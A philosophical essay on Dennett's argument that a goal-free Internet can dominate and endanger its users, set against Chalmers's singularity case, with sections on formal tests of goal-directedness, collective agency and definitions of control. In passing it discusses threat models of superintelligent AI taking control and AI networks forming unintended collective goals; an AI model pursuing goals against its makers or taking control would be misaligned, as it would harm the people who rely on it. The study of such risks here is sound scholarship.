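# Danger and loss of control in networked systems that have no goals

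## Dennett's claim about the Internet

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher at Tufts University who wrote mostly about consciousness and evolution. From 2012 onwards, he argued in a handful of short texts that people worry about the wrong machines. They fear that intelligent robots will take over the world, but they now depend so heavily on the Internet that its failure could wreck their societies. This could happen without the Internet having any goal. His claim raises two questions that also apply to electricity grids, financial markets and networks of artificial intelligence (AI) programs. How can a system with no goal endanger the people who rely on it? What could it mean to lose control of such a system when nothing else takes control?

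A goal here means a state that a system tends to bring about by varying its behaviour when circumstances change. A chess program has the goal of checkmate, since it searches for another route to it if its opponent blocks an attack. A system without a goal can still be dangerous; for example, an avalanche can bury a village.

### The singularity debate

Dennett made the claim in a dispute about the "intelligence explosion", an idea the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that outdid every human at every such activity would therefore design better machines than humans can, those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The more common name for this is the singularity. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the opening piece of a symposium on the subject, traces that word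 to a 1983 article by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

Academic philosophers mostly left the idea alone until 2010, when David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, discussed it at length in *The Singularity*. He started from Good's passage and asked what happens when machines become more intelligent than people. He turned Good's reasoning into premises that a sceptic could accept or reject one at a time. The first is that there will be AI at the human level within centuries. The second is that AI above the human level will follow within decades, and the third is that decades later there will be AI as far above the cleverest humans as humans are above mice. A catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine could stop the process at any step.

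Chalmers argued for each premise separately. Evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, so engineers should be able to produce it too, perhaps by simulating a brain cell by cell. If they do so by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, then extending it will produce greater than human intelligence. The last and largest jump depends on the assumption that every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and several of his critics challenged that assumption.

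By Awret's account, Chalmers spent the second part of his paper on how to get a good outcome, either by building the right values into the machine or by confining it to a virtual world. He leaned towards the view that values are largely independent of intelligence, so a machine could be enormously capable and still pursue something its makers would hate. This worry is therefore about a machine's goals combined with its power to achieve them.

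Awret and Chalmers agreed on the symposium at a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries over two issues. Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*, where he counted about four authors who thought a singularity likely, about eleven who leaned that way, and seven outright sceptics. He placed Dennett among three mild sceptics who downplayed the idea without quite denying it.

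### What Dennett wrote between 2012 and 2017

Dennett (2012), in *The Mystery of David Chalmers*, discusses the Internet only as an aside in a ten-page paper mostly about Chalmers's theory of consciousness. Goebel (2024), in *Dualism (5)*, quotes the passage at length. Dennett calls thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime" because it distracts from a more serious threat that has already arrived, which is that "we are becoming, or have become, enslaved" by the Internet. He grants that the Internet is "not yet AI", but says that given our "abject dependence on it, it might as well be".

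Dennett supports this claim with a series of questions. He asks how many governments, companies and other institutions have a plan for carrying on without the Internet. He also asks how oil companies would get fuel to their distributors, how banks would conduct transactions, how hospitals would update records, and how the local cinema would tell people what is playing. He praises the Internet's engineering and decentralised design but still calls the network fragile.

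In all of these examples, the harm comes from the Internet no longer working. A robot ruler would do harm through its actions, so the passage's comparison of the Internet to a slaveholder is an odd one.

A year later, Dennett described a threat that came from people. In 2013 John Brockman, editor of the website Edge, put his annual question to scientists and other writers, asking what people should be worried about. In *Living Without The Internet For A Couple Of Weeks*, Dennett (2013) began with a worry he had given up. In the early 1980s he had expected computers to widen the gap between rich and poor, and had started campaigning about it, until cheap phones and the Internet connected billions of people. But he saw a danger in this wider access. A poor teenager cannot build a nuclear weapon, which takes millions of dollars and materials that are hard to hide, but with a laptop he can spend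 hours every day searching the world's networks for weak spots, at almost no cost and with little risk of punishment. Dennett thought the Internet "almost invulnerable", but that thousands of people were looking for a way to bring it down.

Dennett proposed that countries rehearse for a long Internet blackout, so that hospitals, pharmacies and petrol stations keep working and people know where to get information they can trust. He compared this to the lifeboat drill that cruise passengers do on their first day at sea. He feared panic most. He admitted to "scant confidence" in his hunches about the main problems and asked whether anyone was an expert.

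Dennett sounded surer in March 2014. García (2014) reported in *El País* that he told the TED conference the Internet will go down, waves of panic will follow around the world, and the task is to get through the first 48 hours. His lifeboats were now the clubs, congregations and neighbourhood groups that the Internet had helped to empty, and that people would need when their phones went dead. He put the chance that he was wrong at 20%. As reported, the forecast has no date, and a prediction that something will fail some day can never turn out false, so the number should not carry much weight.

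In 2015 Dennett wrote again for Edge, in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, this time about automation in general rather than the network. He suggested that the singularity has the makings of an urban legend, with a little scientific plausibility and a delicious punch line about robot rulers. He saw a nearer danger in people handing over control, bit by bit, to "artificial agents that can't think". No single step looks foolish, whether it is using a calculator for long sums or checking train times on a phone instead of memorising them. The same reasoning applies when the stakes are higher, as with a doctor who has a diagnostic program such as IBM's Watson. If the program proves more reliable than any human diagnostician, the doctor has a moral duty to use it and risks a malpractice suit by overruling it. Dennett expected the pattern to hold in law and even in science.

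Dennett did not object to any of this as long as people do not fool themselves about how much the machines understand and keep their own skills in practice. He thought both conditions were hard to meet. His main example of dependence was the Internet. He wrote that it "is not an intelligent agent (well, in some ways it is)", but that if it crashed, people would panic and could destroy their society within days.

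This danger is different from the one in 2012, though the two are easily confused. Lifeboat drills help a hospital cope when a network outage cuts it off from its records, but they don't help when it follows bad advice from a program that is working as built. In that case the hospital trusts the program more than it should, and it needs someone who can notice that the advice is bad.

Dennett kept both concerns in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) but gave more weight to misplaced trust. Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, quotes the central lines of the final chapter. Dennett worried that people would overestimate how much their newest tools comprehend and give them authority "far beyond their competence". He was not worried about "super-intelligent agents destined to enslave us", which he thought possible in principle but far harder to build than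 enthusiasts claimed. His remedies changed accordingly. He wanted people to ridicule needless human touches in software, such as friendly voices and canned asides. He also wanted a law requiring advertisers to admit a product's known shortcomings, as drug companies must list side effects, and prison for makers of systems that hide their gaps and pass for human.

In the same chapter, extracted in *What Have We Done?* (2025), Dennett makes a concession that bears on the quarrel with Chalmers. He writes that people have begun to make artifacts that design and produce further artifacts, which can do the same in turn. Good described the same loop but assumed that each round would be cleverer than the last. Dennett accepted that machines would design machines but doubted that they would soon understand much.

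### The argument step by step

Dennett never numbered his premises. The passage of 2012, read together with the later texts, comes to roughly this:

1. A thing can dominate people's lives without wanting anything.
2. People depend on the Internet for most of their important activities, and nobody can guarantee that it will keep running.
3. That threat is present, while the singularity is speculative.
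4. Thinking about the singularity takes attention away from threats that are present.
5. So attention belongs on the Internet first.

The claim about domination is the easiest to defend, provided that "dominate" means only that people must arrange their lives around something and would suffer badly without it. A river can dominate a farming village in this sense even though it has no goals, because the village would starve if the river dried up.

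Goebel agrees with Dennett that people depend on the Internet but disputes that this is cause for alarm. He argues that the global Internet would be very hard to bring down, and that relying on it is no stranger than relying on the power grid, which plainly makes people better off. He also compares it to the railways. In 1910 a superintendent of the Union Pacific put railway deaths in the United States at one an hour, close to 9,000 a year. In 2009 a train-control system in Washington lost track of a stationary train and nine people died. Automation fails, but it has made travel much safer. All of this may be true, but it doesn't answer Dennett's point. Dennett himself called the Internet wonderful, and a fall in the number of ordinary accidents is poor evidence about the risk of a single enormous one. The comparison with the power grid isn't reassuring either, because the grid is another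 example of the dependence that worries Dennett.

The philosopher Alva Noë raises a better objection in NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, a response to Dennett's June 2017 radio interview, Living on Earth's *Minds, Machines and Evolution*. Noë observes that human beings have always depended on their technology, and that a general breakdown at any point in history would have drastically reorganised life rather than ended it. He grants that dense networks are new. The fire at Alexandria destroyed one library, whereas online collections might all vanish together. He and Dennett disagree about how bad a long outage would be and how fast people would recover. Dennett, who wrote of society collapsing in days, offered intuition on both questions.

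Dennett's contrast between a present threat and a speculative one is weaker than it sounds, because it compares a present condition with a future event. In 2012 people already depended on the Internet, but it had not collapsed, and Dennett had to ask his readers to imagine that it had. A fair comparison would weigh the likelihood and harm of a long blackout against those of a superintelligent machine going wrong, and Dennett did not estimate these. How speculative the singularity is also changes over time, so a judgment from 2012 cannot settle the matter for later readers. Dennett did not argue for that judgment at the time either. Chalmers found only one concrete objection to the singularity in Dennett's commentary, that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on humans and will distort what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still track something people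 care about, and that Dennett had given no reason to reject any of the premises.

Chalmers replied mainly to the point about attention. He answered Dennett together with the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had said that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war mattered more. Chalmers thought they had made an obvious mistake, because a topic can be important even if another is more important. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, he wrote, at least a hundred people ought to be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment.

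Chalmers's reply is logically sound, and it rebuts any suggestion that nobody should work on the singularity. But it refutes less of Dennett's claim than Chalmers's tone implies. Dennett had said that one topic *deflects* public attention from another, which could be true even though the world has enough people to work on both. Neither man produced evidence on this. They largely agreed on priorities, since Chalmers himself allotted at least ten times as many thinkers to the Internet as to the singularity. They disagreed about whether superintelligent machines are a serious prospect, and were still debating that in March 2019, before an audience of more than 1,200 in Brooklyn. *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) introduces that event.

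Even without the ranking, Dennett's argument shows that a system can be dangerous without having goals. People are in danger if they cannot do without a system and cannot be sure of keeping it, whatever the system is like inside. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a technology is safe because it "doesn't want anything."

But Dennett's comparison does not show that goals add no danger. To show that, he would have needed to compare two systems on which people depend equally, one with goals and one without, and give some reason to think them equally dangerous. He compared the Internet of his day with a future superintelligence, which differ in power, probability and date as well as in goals, so the comparison does not isolate how much danger the goals add. His own example of a teenager with a laptop suggests that they add a good deal, because the teenager would look for a network's weakest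 point and a storm would not.

### Slaves without a master

The word "enslaved" does not fit this account well. A slave has a master, who gives orders, profits from the work and could set the slave free. The Internet as a whole does none of these things. Slaves also do not usually dread losing their master, but the disaster Dennett describes is the loss of the Internet.

In the 2012 passage, Dennett counts companies and governments among those who depend on the Internet, so he is not making the familiar complaint that the real masters are the companies that own the cables and platforms or the states that watch the traffic. His use of the metaphor later changed. In 2015 he described the latest AI system as "a mindless slave", which reverses the roles, and by 2017 he reserved the verb "enslave" for the superintelligent agents he did not expect.

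Dennett's examples best fit a reading of "enslaved" as "dependent", meaning that people can no longer stop using the Internet without a loss they could not accept. They have given up a freedom, but nobody needs to have gained it. The argument therefore doesn't require a master, though the word "enslaved" still suggests somebody's will, which the argument doesn't supply.

If the Internet is an intelligent agent "in some ways", as Dennett wrote in a parenthesis in 2015, then perhaps there is a master after all, in a weak sense. Dennett did not explain which ways he meant. He should have, because on his own theory, the intentional stance, whether something counts as an agent depends on how well one can predict it by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

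## What it means for a system to have goals

Whether the Internet is an agent "in some ways", as Dennett put it, depends on what it takes for something to have a goal. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow gave an answer that doesn't involve minds. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises it this way: a system is directed at a goal if it senses a gap between its current state and a target state and acts to reduce the gap through feedback. A thermostat does this by measuring a room's temperature, comparing it with the setting, and switching the heating on if the room is too cold.

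A thermostat's set temperature is a goal because the thermostat uses feedback to adjust its heating. If a window is open, it makes up for the lost heat by heating for longer. A stone rolling towards the foot of a hill makes no such adjustment, so if a ledge stops it halfway, it stays there.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* points out that the feedback account doesn't explain why a system with several possible targets pursues one rather than another. The account is also hard to apply unless someone can look inside the system and find its sensor and target. That is easy with a thermostat, but nobody would know where to look in a country or the Internet.

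Dennett's intentional stance avoids this problem by judging a system from the outside. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. From the design stance, one assumes it will do what its makers built it to do, such as an alarm clock ringing at the set time. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent and asks what it would do given its beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, people are entitled to ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it.

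Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone follows a parabola. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path, whereas Newton's laws give the shape directly. The thermostat, which Dennett called the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance, is a borderline case because "if the room is colder than the setting, heat it" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. For a game-playing computer, the intentional description is much simpler. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays well even when it only reacts to the board and does not search ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, far longer than "it wants to win".

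### Testing for goals by watching behaviour

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They treat "the system is an agent" and "the system is a device" as rival hypotheses, work out how probable the observed behaviour is under each, and use Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent.

A small example shows how this works. Something is moving around a large grid, and an observer records ten moves, each of them up, down, left or right. One hypothesis is that it is a device that moves at random. The other is that it is an agent heading for one of sixteen marked squares, and that it makes the best move 90% of the time. The observer doesn't know which square it might be heading for, so each gets a probability of 1/16. Suppose all ten moves turn out to be the best moves towards one particular square. Ignoring the small contribution from the other fifteen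 squares, the likelihoods are:

- random device: (1/4)^10 ≈ 0.00000095
- agent: (1/16)(0.9)^10 ≈ 0.022

These moves are about 23,000 times more probable from an agent than from a device. Even an observer who initially thought devices were a thousand times more common than agents should now favour the agent by 23 to 1.

But a random device is a weak alternative to compare with the agent. Suppose all ten moves were to the right because the marked square lay in that direction. A device that moves in one fixed direction 90% of the time could also explain them. If that direction is equally likely to be any of the four, the device's likelihood is (1/4)(0.9)^10 ≈ 0.087, which is four times the agent's. So ten moves in a straight line are no evidence of a goal.

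A detour is much better evidence of a goal. Suppose walls leave only one route to the square, with eight moves to the right, one up and one down. The agent's likelihood is still 0.022, because each move is the best one available. The fixed-direction device moves in its set direction 90% of the time and in each of the other three directions 1/30 of the time, so its likelihood falls to (1/4)(0.9)^8(1/30)^2 ≈ 0.00012. The likelihood ratio is now about 180 to 1 in favor of the agent.

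Detours can also be misleading evidence of a goal, since a slightly more complex device can make them. Orseau and colleagues ran their test on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Agents tried to reach one of the balloons, while devices chose each move by a fixed rule based on the previous move and the contents of the square ahead. The test classified a system that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, with odds of more than 900 to 1. Another system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the test still classified it as an agent because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. The test classified a system that ran in circles as a device.

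Orseau and colleagues also tested a system that turned whenever it met a wall, and found that this rule predicted its path better than a desire for any of the balloons did. They thought that the system, which can seem to want to avoid walls, no longer seems purposeful once one sees the simple rule behind it. Their calculation doesn't quite show this, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals they tested. The result of such a test depends on which goals and devices the tester included.

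*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also objects that the test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, so a test based only on behaviour could wrongly count it as an agent. The paper proposes changing the situation to see what happens. It defines an agent as a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay as it was if the pipe were wider.

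Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, 0.30. Now an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse time to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start heading left, while one that goes right out of habit will keep going right. Changing the ice instead would test the mouse just as well. If it slipped three times out of four, it would have to head left to end up on the right, where the cheese usually is.

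The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They take the same view of most programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), because the training process adapts to a changed world but the finished program generally doesn't.

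The thermostat has a goal according to the 1943 account, is a borderline case for Dennett, and is not an agent for Kenton and colleagues. These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. A thermostat has a goal but can reach it only under a narrow range of circumstances. It can cope with a change in the weather but not with a change in what its own switch does. A person who wants a warm room can cope with far more. Saying which changes a system can cope with is usually more informative than arguing about whether it "really" has a goal. None of this settles whether the system feels anything. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition of Kenton and colleagues, calls it a functional notion of agency, and notes that AI researchers generally require much less of an agent than people do when they discuss human beings.

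MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a measure of degree. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by guessing at random:

goal-directedness = average log-probability of the choices under the best goal-seeking model − average log-probability under random choice

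Suppose a mouse can go towards the cheese or away from it, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-seeking model also gives 80%, so the first term is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. The second term is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. No system can score above zero for an outcome that it cannot affect.

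MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure on programs that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the programs made more random moves. It also fell when the researchers made the target area larger, even though the programs still behaved as well as possible. This makes sense, because reaching a target is weak evidence that a system was aiming for it if most ways of behaving would get there.

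They acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which outcomes one thinks to measure, so a low score may only mean that one measured the wrong ones. The method also requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, so past observations are not enough.

More recent work has tried to separate having a goal from being good at reaching it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how readily a language model uses its abilities to reach a goal, and reports that most of the tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model text maps of grids and asked it to reach a target square. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it reached the target every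 time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. From the model's internal activity, they also recovered a rough map showing its position and the target's. They concluded that researchers need to examine a system's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

### Four things that people call goals

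Before applying any of these tests to the Internet, one has to be clear about whose goal is in question. People use the word for at least four things:

- A designer's purpose is what the builders meant the thing to do. The Internet's engineers meant it to carry data between computers without relying on a central exchange. A thing keeps its purpose when it breaks: a stopped clock is still for telling the time, although it no longer tends to bring anything about.
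- A user's aim is what somebody wants to do with the thing. A doctor uses the Internet to fetch a patient's records, and the teenager in Dennett's example uses it to look for weak spots.
- A part's target is a state that one component regulates. A computer sending a large file typically speeds up while the data gets through and slows down when some of it goes missing, under rules that engineers strengthened after the congestion collapse of 1986.
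- A goal of the whole is a state that the entire system tends to bring about by varying its behaviour.

A goal-free system has no goal as a whole, even if its designers, users and parts have goals. A traffic jam, for example, has no goal of its own. The drivers want to get home, some of the cars regulate their own speed, and engineers built the road to keep traffic moving, but the jam serves none of these goals.

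Conversely, a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give the example of an actor-critic, a common kind of machine-learning program. One component, the actor, chooses the actions that the other, the critic, rates most highly. The critic adjusts its ratings to match the real rewards more closely. Neither component is maximising the reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a simple one-step case, that one can accurately describe the pair as a single agent that does. So finding no overall goal in any of the Internet's parts is not enough to show that the Internet has none.

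### Does the Internet as a whole have a goal?

Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test for groups in the spirit of Dennett. A group counts as one agent if treating it as a single goal-seeker predicts its behaviour, including after someone has interfered with its members. They tried this in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, in which each country voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new levels of pollution by treating each country as a single agent. Their baseline prediction was that nothing would change.

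| How the country decides | Error when treating countries as agents, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (citizens report how much they value each outcome and may pay for their influence on it) | 95% smaller |
| Median vote | 89% smaller |
| Random dictator (one citizen, picked by chance, decides) | 9% larger |

In this simulation, whether a country behaved like an agent depended on how it combined its citizens' wishes. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. It used very simple preferences, and real countries are more complicated, but the result suggests what to look for in other systems.

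The Internet has no vote, board or budget that commits all of its networks, companies and users to one course of action. This makes it less likely that the Internet as a whole has a goal, but doesn't rule it out, since an actor and a critic can share a goal without voting. A theorem by Jørgensen and colleagues rules out collective agency in one situation. Roughly, a group is not an agent in any interesting sense if its members follow fixed rules that stay the same whatever rules everyone else follows, provided that the description of the group includes everything its decisions depend on. The theorem could apply to a network of computers running programs that never change. It wouldn't apply to the Internet if one includes the companies that keep rewriting those programs, because the companies respond to one another.

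Possible goals have to be considered one at a time. The most plausible one for the Internet is keeping data flowing between all connected computers. When a cable breaks, the networks around it usually send the data by other routes. This looks much like the detour in the grid, and it is probably the best sense one can make of Dennett's "in some ways". Someone who ascribes this goal to the Internet can usefully predict that most traffic will survive the loss of one cable.

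In other cases, someone who thought that the Internet was trying to keep everyone connected would wrongly expect data to take any open route. Each network chooses routes partly according to its own commercial agreements, and it may refuse to carry data between two other networks that don't pay it. Two computers can then be unable to reach each other even though working cables connect them. Knowing about the agreements would prevent the mistake. Where the supposed goal does lead to the right prediction, so do the rules that the networks follow. The designers' purpose and the parts' targets seem to explain everything that the goal of the whole was meant to explain.

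The Internet has spread for decades, but its growth is probably a by-product of many separate investments rather than a goal of the Internet as a whole. Companies mostly lay cables where they expect customers or governments to pay for them. Suppose that connecting a remote valley stopped being profitable and no government offered a subsidy. If the Internet had the goal of spreading, one would expect it to reach the valley in some other way, but the valley would more likely go without.

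None of this is a formal test, which would be very hard to carry out. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues requires trying out different behaviours in the environment, and nobody can rerun the world with a different Internet. They also point out that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't prove there isn't one. The case for calling the Internet goal-free is that its behaviour is easier to predict from facts about its parts than from the obvious candidate goals.

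### Global brains and corporations

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has long argued that people and computers, linked by the Internet, are forming a "global brain" that processes information for humanity somewhat as a nervous system does for a body. It hardly matters that no router or user has the goals of the whole, since no single neuron wants what a person wants, and the actor-critic example supports this point. But people ascribe goals to one another because doing so helps them predict what the other person is likely to do next. Ascribing goals to the global brain should likewise help us predict something it will do, beyond solving the problems that users bring to it, that we would not expect from its users and companies.

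The case that corporations have goals is much stronger. In *Emergences*, a discussion on Edge, the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2019) argued that people who worry about superintelligent machines with goals of their own overlook the corporations and nation states that already fit the description. He regards them as hybrids of people and technology, with "emergent goals" that don't quite match those of their founders, shareholders, employees or customers. They are very good at gathering resources, which gives them the power to gather more. Information technology has helped them hold together at a larger size. It has also removed a check on them, because an employee could once ignore a senseless or unkind company rule, but now software often enforces the rule and the employee can't help even if he wants to.

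Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who took part in the discussion, described how such goals change as a company grows. A small restaurant tries to make money and survive. A huge chain also tries to control its surroundings, for example by influencing regulations and advertising to consumers.

If a large company loses a market, gets a new chief executive or faces a new law, one can still predict fairly safely that it will look for other ways to make money. The Internet's supposed goals did not allow this kind of prediction. Kenton and colleagues used a firm setting its price as their standard example of an agent. Corporations also have boards, budgets and chains of command, which turn many people's wishes into one decision. Hillis is therefore probably right that many corporations have goals of their own. This will be truer of some companies than others, and one in which the most insistent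 person each week gets their way may be closer to the random dictator.

Some of what emerges from a corporation is not a goal. Hillis mentions that Facebook's business model made conspiracy theory groups easier to form, although nobody at the company had decided on this. He calls this an emergent property, which seems the right term. If such groups had stopped attracting users, there is no reason to think that Facebook would have looked for another way to promote them. Holding users' attention was plausibly a goal of the company, and the groups were a side effect.

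The psychologist Alison Gopnik questioned the more pessimistic part of Hillis's account. She said the historian David Runciman had made the same argument about corporations and states and had traced these new agents to industrialisation. But people on average became healthier and safer after industrialisation, and she saw no reason in principle why corporations' goals must conflict with those of human beings. Hillis answered that it depends on the balance of power, which he thought technology might be shifting towards corporations. They disagreed about how dangerous these goals are, but neither denied that corporations have them. The Internet contains many corporations, so some of its largest parts are agents even if the whole is not.

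### Is "goal-free" a fact about the system?

If having a goal depends on the observer's stance, calling the Internet goal-free may seem to describe the observer rather than the Internet. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgment about agency rests on prior choices about where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting. They note that any system with outputs can be described as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The choice of boundary matters for the Internet. If the boundary includes only the cables and software, the system follows rules that others wrote for it, but if it also includes the engineers, the system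 rewrites its own rules.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. When a mouse runs towards a piece of cheese, its behaviour fits many descriptions of what it wants, such as that piece or any cheese, now or by tomorrow. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The Internet has billions of users, so this is a serious practical problem.

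Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a system solves the problem either. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This only shows that the program could not identify the task from those weights. Arghal and colleagues did find traces of a target when they examined a language model's activity while it worked on a task.

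The best reply to the objection is that ascribing a goal to a system helps us predict its behavior in some cases more than in others. If I say that a working thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, I can predict what it will do when someone opens a window. If I say that a rock has the goal of being a rock, I can't predict anything new. Jørgensen and colleagues make the same point about describing something as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. That description fits everything and never leads to a false prediction, but only because we can't use it to predict anything. Two people could settle whether assuming a goal helps predict what the Internet will do by betting on their forecasts, and the result would not depend on anyone's stance. One would assume a goal, and the other would use only facts about the Internet's parts.

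Abel and colleagues suggest that we could choose between frames by their predictive or explanatory power. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but a car can still exceed the speed limit relative to the road. Similarly, once people have agreed on a boundary, a list of possible goals and a rival explanation, the claim that a system has no goals is true or false. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept much of this, since they say that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system.

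*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes testing whether a system's physical workings are consistent with having beliefs and acting on them in the best way to reach a goal. This test doesn't rely on comparing predictions, but it requires a complete model of the system, which nobody has for the Internet.

The objection is partly right, because the verdict can depend on how much the observer can calculate. Someone with unlimited computing power could predict AlphaGo's moves from its internal numbers without ever mentioning winning. Real observers can't, and may need to ascribe a goal to a system whose parts are too numerous or too obscure to follow. This may become normal with networks of AI agents. Jørgensen and colleagues developed their test partly because they worried that many simple AI systems could inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has.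 The members of such a network can revise their own rules in response to one another, so the theorem about fixed rules does not guarantee that the network has no goals.

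## What it means to control a system, and to lose control of it

A system with no goals can still get out of control. Controlling a system is different from merely causing what it does. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrates the difference by comparing ballistic flight with remote control. Someone who fires a rifle causes the bullet's flight but can't correct it if wind blows the bullet off course. Someone who guides a missile also causes its flight, but can see where it is heading and correct it, as long as feedback about its position arrives in time.

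The controller also needs a way to act on each of the thing's degrees of freedom, which is the engineering term for the ways it can vary. Dennett used the example of a drone and its joystick to argue that each degree of freedom needs its own control. If a pilot can change a drone's height and direction but not its speed, the pilot doesn't control its speed, however good the picture from the camera is.

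Dennett defined control in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will. Roughly, A controls B if A can put B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A must therefore want something, while B only needs to have more than one possible state. A driver controls a car, but a car that breaks down and makes her late isn't controlling her, because it doesn't want anything.

If this is right, a goal-free system can escape people's control but cannot control them. A river that bursts its banks has escaped the control of the engineers who built them. It hasn't taken control of the village it floods, because it doesn't want the village to be in any particular state. *Agency as Internal Control* discusses a sunflower that follows a field of light. The sun directs the flower without controlling it, since it would shine in the same way if the flower stayed still. By Dennett's own definition, an Internet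 without desires could not enslave anyone.

### Controllers without desires

Other accounts of control don't require desires. Winning and Bechtel (2018), in *Rethinking Causality in Biological and Neural Mechanisms*, agree that control is more than one process causing another, but they apply the word to some very simple devices, such as the governor James Watt designed for the steam engine. An engine that drives several machines tends to speed up when someone disconnects one of them. Watt attached a spindle with hinged arms to the engine's flywheel. When the wheel turns faster, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the wheel turns more slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. The speed therefore approaches a target or oscillates around it.

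Another of their examples is an enzyme that helps cells break down sugar and make ATP, a molecule that supplies the cell with energy. The enzyme works more slowly when the cell already has plenty of ATP, so the cell doesn't waste sugar.

These examples do little to weaken Dennett's definition. A governor has no feelings about an engine's speed, but it has a goal in the same minimal sense that a thermostat does. If "wants" only means having such a goal, the governor controls the engine on both accounts, and a system with no goal still controls nothing.

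Winning's *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* creates more difficulty for Dennett because it describes control without mentioning goals. Winning borrows Donald MacKay's idea that a controller has a large effect on another process while supplying little of its energy. A driver's foot on the accelerator supplies almost none of the energy that moves the car, whereas an avalanche that pushes a house downhill supplies all the energy that moves the house. Winning adds that the controller's effect must be systematically related to the condition it detects. Keeping something close to a target is one such relationship, but he allows many others.

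By this standard, a pedestrian crossing controls traffic. Someone presses a button, the light turns red, and the cars' own brakes bring them to a stop. But the crossing has no goal, and it does nothing if drivers ignore the red light. A police officer who wanted the cars to stop would blow a whistle, step into the road or write down number plates. Closed-ended control is Winning's term for a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, like that of the crossing. In open-ended control, the controller finds an appropriate response even in circumstances that nobody listed in advance. He thinks people usually mean open-ended control when they ask whether a human being is "in control" of something.

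So a goal-free system can control people in the sense that it directs their behaviour in a regular way, but it can't compensate when they resist. People who fear that machines will take control are usually thinking of something more like the police officer than the pedestrian crossing, and Dennett's conclusion holds for that kind of control.

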